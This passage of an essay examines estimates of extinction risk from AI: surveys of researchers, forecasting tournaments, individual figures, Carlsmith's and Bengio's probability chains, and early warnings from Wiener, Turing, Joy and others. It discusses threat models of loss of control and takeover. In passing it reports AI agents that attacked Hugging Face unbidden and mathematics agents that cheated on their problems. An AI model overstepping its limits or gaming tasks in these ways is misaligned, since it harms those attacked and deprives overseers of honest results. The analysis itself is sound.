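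For another question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome. That assumption should raise the risk, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was only 9%. Having to leave room for the good outcomes probably lowered their answers.

Wording affected the dates even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

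The survey is still good evidence for the looser claim that a large share of published AI researchers did not consider the danger negligible in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and a majority gave at least 5%. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

### Objections to the question and the sample

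Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in an AI survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion.

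The complaint about that assumption is fair, but it doesn't apply to the 5% figure, because none of the three extinction questions included the assumption. The separate question that did include it had the lowest mean.

Dietterich's more general point, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea, is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. When the question included examples of rare events and their odds, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to thinking about probabilities and would presumably shift less, but even a thousandth of that effect would lower their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

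Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspects that people who get less email, often junior ones, were more likely to reply. She also objects that the survey's six venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics point out that AI Impacts, the organisation that ran the survey, has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

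With a 15% response rate, people who worry about AI could easily have been overrepresented. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague about the subject, and when they checked some of the questions for response bias, they found no large bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much worse the bias could have been. It surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about this risk. Before the event, their mean answer to an adapted version of the question was 50.5%, three times the mean among the researchers in Grace's survey.

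Counting AI systems' answers as extra evidence would mostly mean counting the human surveys twice. Kauk put the first version of the question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than people's do, but the models learned from what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

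### Do the researchers know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (10%) replied. About 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

The 78% who agreed with that statement do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. About 43% of the same respondents agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, because a researcher can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it.

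Respondents tended to hold one of two sets of beliefs. Some saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can always turn off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the literature on AI safety. Most of these experts did not know instrumental convergence, one of the central arguments, well. Field writes that only 21% had heard of it, but that conflicts with the paper's detailed results, in which 63% had never heard of the term or had *only* heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

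Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help. That may be true, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read the literature. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field belonged to, and in a sample this small they could account for part of the pattern.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey questions were different, so the figures can't show how much opinion changed, if at all. Support for slowing down also doesn't indicate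 how likely researchers think doom is, since someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both favour it.

### Superforecasters against experts

People can know how to build AI without knowing how to forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that paired experts on various global risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The 169 participants wrote out their reasons, read each other's, and could win money for persuading others.

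The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the same figures for AI.

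According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Alexander's blog, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that everyone could accept. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some of this may be due to how the tournament was run. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament.

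The institute tried again under better conditions for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent weeks on the question. Neither group moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at about 20%, and the sceptics' at about 0.12%.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. But the participants expected the answer to their best question to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

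The two sides disagreed about how much this decade's events could reveal about the rest of the century. The sceptics mostly started from how rarely anything wipes out a species as numerous and adaptable as ours, and they wanted very strong evidence before abandoning that starting point. The worried group thought a new kind of intelligence made the historical record a poor guide. More argument is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because each side can accept all the other's facts without changing its view.

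### Whose forecasts have held up?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have known answers so far. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

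Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who writes about AI and was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, at the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

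It is tempting to conclude that the experts were right about extinction too. That doesn't follow, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly

P(AI powerful enough to do it by 2100) × P(extinction, given such AI)

Suppose a superforecaster had put the first probability at 90% and the second at 0.42%. The product is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. If the progress of the past four years then convinced this person that such AI is certain, the estimate would rise to 0.42%, still only about a seventh of the experts' 3%. Nearly all of the disagreement would be about the second probability, which benchmark scores don't measure.

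Accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views of long-run risk. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, partly because both had been far too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Expecting rapid change does not always make a forecast more accurate. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes much longer than invention.

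Still, the superforecasters' record on AI should make us trust them somewhat less. Anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress can no longer justify it that way. Faster progress may also raise the second probability, since it leaves less time to find and fix faults.

Waiting until 2100 will not do much to show which group forecast better. If humanity gets there without an AI catastrophe, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because they gave it a 99.6% chance and the experts gave it 97%. If a catastrophe ends in extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A weather forecaster who often says "3%" can be checked against hundreds of days, but a forecast about this century can be checked only once.

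### What the famous figures refer to

The best-known estimates come from individuals. Newspapers often print them next to each other, although they refer to different outcomes over different periods.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | June 2024 | Human extinction | Not specified |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | AI turns out "catastrophic" | Not specified |
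| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Not specified |

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the highest figure in the table, but he may not be the most worried person in it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes his phrase, which could cover a terrible outcome that humanity survives. Hubinger's number is lower, but it is for a much stronger claim, that everyone will die within a decade.

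Converting a risk estimate from one time span to another requires an assumption about when the danger comes. Hubinger's figure is consistent with a risk that stays at 10% per decade, which would add up to about 54% by 2100. It is also consistent with nearly all of the risk coming in the few years after someone first builds superintelligence, in which case the total might be barely above 10%.

Some people also estimate the risk on the assumption that a particular event will happen, while others don't. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that he puts the risk at 50% *if* someone builds superintelligence. Someone who agreed with him but thought superintelligence had only a one in five chance of being built would put the overall risk at 10%.

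Hinton's own reasoning leads him to put the risk above 50%, and he lowers that to 10–20% because other well-informed people disagree. This is reasonable, but LeCun's disagreement is presumably one of his reasons for lowering it, so anyone who averages the lower figure with LeCun's counts LeCun's view twice.

The figure of 10% comes up suspiciously often. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, which seems right. People who say 10% usually mean that the danger is serious but that they don't expect it to happen, and few of them could justify 10% over 5% or 20%.

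### Breaking the question into steps

A probability is easier to argue about when its author shows how it was built. Bengio proposes asking experts about four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its laws or structure:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
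- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even after A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose someone sets A at 0.5, B at 0.5, C at 0.3 and D at 0.8. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the chance of at least one is 0.65. The risk is 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.065, or 6.5%.

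Raising the last value from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the risk from 6.5% to 1.6%. No other change this small has as much effect. Raising PB from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes deliberate misuse almost certain, increases the risk only from 6.5% to 9.3%. Two people could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and how badly people will behave, and still give estimates that differ by a factor of four because one trusts the defences more.

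PD is also easy to overestimate, because the defences have to work every time. Suppose they have a 98% chance of stopping each dangerous system, and ten such systems appear. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which is only just enough to justify the 0.8 in the example.

Bengio's figure of 20% started from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn that capability against humanity on a large scale. Together these give a little over 25%, so he apparently expected defences to reduce the risk very little. His definition of catastrophe also includes severe damage to democracy and human rights, from which humanity might recover.

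Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered only the loss-of-control route, up to 2070, and estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
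| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The following year he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

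His 5% and the 6.5% from Bengio's formula measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. The 5% covers about half a century, leaves out misuse and counts only permanent losses. The 6.5% covers AI built within ten years, includes misuse and also counts disasters that humanity survives.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky has argued that calculations like Carlsmith's tend to come out too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His favourite example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and suggested a 50% chance for each. Multiplied together, these gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won the nomination.

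Silver's stages depended on one another. A candidate who survives the first three has proved stronger than expected and should get much better odds in the later ones. Likewise, anyone who imagines that misaligned AI systems have already done enormous damage should also imagine that those systems are very capable and that institutions have failed to contain them, and both make the next premise more likely. Carlsmith correctly made each number conditional on the earlier ones, but it is hard to take six suppositions seriously in a row.

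People are also reluctant to give probabilities as high as 95%, and in a long chain of premises that caution can greatly lower the final estimate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 70% give 12%. Raising Carlsmith's first five figures to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% would change none of them by more than 20 percentage points, but it would nearly quadruple the result, to about 20%.

Averaging experts' estimates for each step before multiplying causes a related error. Suppose half of all experts expect superhuman AI soon and distrust the defences (PA of 0.9, PD of 0.5), while the other half doubt it will come soon and trust the defences (PA of 0.1, PD of 0.99). With the same values for B and C as before, the first group's risk is about 29% and the second's is under 0.1%, for an average of 14.7%. Averaging the inputs first gives 8.3%. Bengio recommends averaging the products, which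 avoids this error.

None of this proves that the true risk is high. Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also overstate the risk. A pessimist can list ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each a 90% chance, and arrive at a 65% chance of disaster. An outcome tends to look unlikely when someone breaks it into many necessary steps. Carlsmith's 5% therefore should not reassure anyone very much, and his premises are more useful than the number he gets by multiplying them. If one reader gives the third premise 5% and another gives it 90%, they at least know that they disagree about alignment and can look at the evidence on that.

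### Are such numbers any use to policymakers?

Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these surveys do a careful risk analysis, and he points out that nobody asks them to justify their predictions. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit separately. Van Erven goes further and calls vague talk of extinction a smokescreen that distracts from urgent current problems.

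The evidence supports much of Dietterich's complaint. Researchers' estimates double when the question names a particular cause, and superforecasters and experts still disagree widely after months of paid debate. A government would be foolish to put a figure like 5% into a cost-benefit calculation and treat the result as a measurement.

But governments still have to judge the risk, even if the estimates are unreliable. A government that does nothing because of that unreliability is acting as if the risk were close to zero, which is no better supported than 5%. The true risk could be well above or well below the estimates.

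How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents costs little and would make sense whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.4% or 20%. Banning the development of superintelligence would mean giving up or delaying large benefits, perhaps including cures for diseases, so a government considering a ban would badly want to know which figure is nearer the truth. The surveys are too imprecise to show this, but they are good enough to justify inexpensive measures and the research Dietterich asks for, starting with how well the defences in Bengio's formula work.

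## Who gave early warnings, and how were they received?

Decades before anyone surveyed scientists about the odds, some were warning that machines might escape human control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about the danger in *Science* in May 1960. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. They disagreed about whether a machine can do anything its makers did not intend, which people were still arguing about after the attack on Hugging Face.

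### Wiener, Samuel and the draughts program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) completely rejected the claim that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, which many people at the time used to dismiss the danger. His best evidence was a program that played draughts. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to features such as how many pieces it has and how freely they can move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops occasionally to review earlier games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

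Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he feared they would understand it too late. A factory owner who programmed his bottle factory for maximum output could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who cannot step in quickly enough need to be certain that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire".

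Samuel had written the draughts program and knew it better than Wiener did. He insisted in his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is "not a genie" and has no will. He said that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

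Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Long after Wiener's death, he was asked to comment on one of Wiener's papers for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified.

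Samuel is still right that a dangerous machine would not need a will of its own, and that people who imagine one are usually confused. His remark about subsidiary intentions describes how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. But he assumed that programmers specify a machine's intentions in advance. That was roughly true of his own program, since he had chosen the factors it could weigh, but it is not true of a modern neural network. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although their instructions specified a different method. Perhaps they did only what their training had put into them, but that is no longer reassuring if nobody knew what it was.

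Another of Samuel's claims has proved much less accurate. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article, reports Samuel's view that people must always understand a task better than the machine they instruct, and so will "necessarily be on top". But nobody understood how to solve the Navier–Stokes problem before an AI system solved it.

Samuel allowed one exception, a machine built like the brain, with connections that grow stronger when it responds correctly. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already made a simple one, the Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters. Samuel granted that this approach might in theory produce something that acted independently of people, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that the parts would cost more than a billion billion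 dollars, but his own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) come to about $10.5 billion. Frontier models are not copies of the brain, but they descend from machines like Rosenblatt's, so the exception Samuel set aside turned out to be important.

Wiener's points about speed and purpose have held up well. Google DeepMind's mathematics agents took 27 minutes to cheat on all their remaining problems, and OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face breach. He was less convincing when he compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters and concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. The Claude models of autumn 2026 were more capable than their predecessors and cheated less, which is some evidence against him, though they are far from complete intelligence.

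Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings, which was unfair to Wiener himself. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was real and was essentially "intellectual laziness", meaning people's failure to think about what machines can and cannot do.

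### What Turing expected

Alan Turing had gone further than Wiener in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes his prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". In the other talk, Turing compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

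Turing's chief opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing also worked. In 1949 Jefferson argued that the idea of thinking machines suited political dogmas hostile to human happiness and weakened religious beliefs that supported good conduct. Even if he was right, that had no bearing on whether people could build such machines. After Turing's death, Jefferson remembered him as a "childlike" genius who had never quite grown up.

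Turing may not have meant his prediction that machines would take control as a warning. Gonçalves reads it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their status, and thinks Turing hoped that learning machines would spread power more widely. It is safer to cite Turing as expecting this outcome than as wanting people to prevent it.

In the 1960s the public heard a lot about menacing computers. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes films in which computers seize power, and quotes a comic poem from 1961 in which scientists fear that the machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". But more of the serious debate was about automation and jobs. Burck discussed a warning that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge, and found the warning itself reassuring, as a sign that people were unlikely to overlook the problem.

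### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy's critics gave him a similar answer in 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had written much of the software that ran the early internet. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, points out in his reply that Joy had also co-chaired a committee advising the US president on information technology.

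Bill Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until 1998, when a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar convinced him that they might come soon. He calculated that computers would be powerful enough for them by about 2030. Self-replication frightened him most. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot, a microbe or a molecular machine might make copies of itself, and building one might take only knowledge, not rare materials or a large factory.

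Joy's article also contains an early version of the argument about gradual disempowerment. He quotes a passage predicting that people will leave more and more decisions to machines because machines make better ones, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues described nearly the same outcome 25 years later.

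Joy told his readers that he was "not a Luddite", and his best-known critics agreed. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, call him "awe-inspiring". John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They objected that Joy foresaw the technology but overlooked the society around it. In the 1950s futurists had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours drastically slowed nuclear power. Consumer boycotts were starting to do the same to genetically modified food. They also thought Joy took enormous steps for granted, like someone who counts "1, 2, 3 . . . a million".

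Brown and Duguid said nanotechnology was still almost entirely on the drawing board. They were right, and nobody has yet built the self-replicating molecular machines that Joy feared. But they were wrong about AI. They called worries about robots premature because robots were unable to learn "in any significant way" and computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's abilities. Machines can now learn, so most of that reassurance is gone.

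Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy. The economist Thomas Malthus had predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells had predicted that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both men had helped prevent these outcomes by warning people. Their argument is a good reason to listen to warnings, but it offers little reassurance, because warnings work only if people respond. Nuclear power is also a more favorable precedent than it looks, because part of the public's resistance came from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which left nearly everyone alive to learn from them.

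### The 2009 panel

AI researchers gave their first organised answer to the warnings in 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who all later criticised how people talk about extinction. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA.

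*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to nearer problems. Its members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

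The interim report recommends explaining to the public why scientists feel comfortable, but gives very few reasons for the scepticism itself. It comes closest when it compares AI researchers with the biologists of 1975. The biologists faced urgent decisions about a technique that had suddenly begun to work, while AI researchers openly described their own field's progress as somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a sensible reason to think the danger was distant, but not to think it would be small when it came.

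A second group, which considered shorter-term problems, was more prescient. It imagined malicious software that would learn about people and organisations over a long period and then do damage in a "sophisticated and potentially secretive manner". The group assumed that criminals or hostile governments would direct the software, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so without anyone directing them to.

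Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later recalled in the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings came from outside AI and that researchers felt they were "too alarmist" and perhaps overhyped. One of the outside groups was the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, a prospect the panel doubted.

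Selman adds that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than 50 years of trying. The field had not predicted that neural networks, an approach many researchers had abandoned, would start to work once they had enough data and computing power. The panel's confidence had therefore depended partly on a forecast about its own field that failed within five years. Selman still saw no consensus on what to do, and pointed out that restricting AI's underlying methods would be much harder than containing experiments with DNA had been.

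### Bostrom's book and overpopulation on Mars

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a large audience in 2014. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, describes it as a New York Times bestseller endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Some AI researchers took it seriously enough to argue with it at length. Goertzel (2015) discusses the book alongside related work, including Yudkowsky's, in a review essay of more than 30 pages.

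By then, people inside the field were also giving warnings. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". It also quotes Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, warning of "species-ending problems". Critics could no longer say that only outsiders were worried, but many kept responding to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were easier targets.

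An open letter of January 2015 attracted support from both camps, largely because it asked for little. The passage quoted in *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, calls for research into making AI more beneficial as well as more capable. It names the 2009 panel as an example of such work, though that panel had doubted that people would lose control of AI. Signing the letter was therefore poor evidence that someone feared extinction. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Alexander's earlier blog, lists eminent researchers who expressed serious concern, but argues that they were closer to the sceptics than such lists imply. Both sides mostly thought that a few bright people should start working on the problem, and that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

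Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 he told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, once people had colonised the planet, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet.

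Ng did not rule out the danger, but he thought it might be hundreds or thousands of years away because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did. He was right that people learn from far less data, but machines did not have to learn the way people do to translate well. When the interviewer asked what he expected in 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms and gave no date.

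Ng's comparison with Mars depends almost entirely on when dangerous AI would arrive. If it were centuries away, he would have been right to work on something else. The comparison also assumes that the problem would grow slowly, as a population does, so people could see it coming and start work in time. Anyone who thought an intelligence explosion was possible would reject that assumption, whatever date they expected.

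Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports a shorter version that Ng gave in March 2016, the week a Google program began beating one of the world's best Go players. Ng said he didn't object to a committee that studied killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it". He had already been on one, the 2009 panel. He worried more about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years.

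### The Luddite Award

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists", a loose group of scientists and celebrities who claimed that AI could spell doom for humanity. ITIF named Musk and Hawking among them. The group won 27% of a public vote. The nine other nominees included the state of Ohio, for banning red-light cameras, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons.

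ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, did not think the winners were Luddites. He called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk did in advancing AI. He complained that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and would reduce support for research. That prediction has done badly, since AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. In giving the award, ITIF did not try to show that the winners were wrong about AI.

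### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, did offer evidence from a survey. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies (41%). No respondent expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) answered "never".

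Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He also printed some of the fellows' comments. In one, which BioEdge repeats, an anonymous fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump.

Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni used that answer as evidence that Russell saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, protested that Etzioni had "completely misconstrued" Russell's reply. The survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Etzioni linked the two by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied that,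 by that reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom thought that experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates, and his book did not depend on superintelligence being close.

Dafoe and Russell were clearly right on that point, but they read too much into some of their own evidence. They suggested that Etzioni could have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The fellows had only said when they expected it, and the 59% who never replied may have thought differently. Dafoe and Russell also cited an earlier survey of Bostrom's, in which more than half of the leading researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. That range includes many outcomes far milder than extinction.

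Their most memorable example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. But Brown and Duguid had used nuclear power to make the opposite point, citing the home nuclear plants that were predicted but never came. Neither example is much evidence of how often experts are wrong.

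Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had graciously accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, defended his own survey as useful data, and left the remaining disagreements to time. The survey's first ten-year period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as all 80 fellows had expected. The next answer covers the period until 2041.

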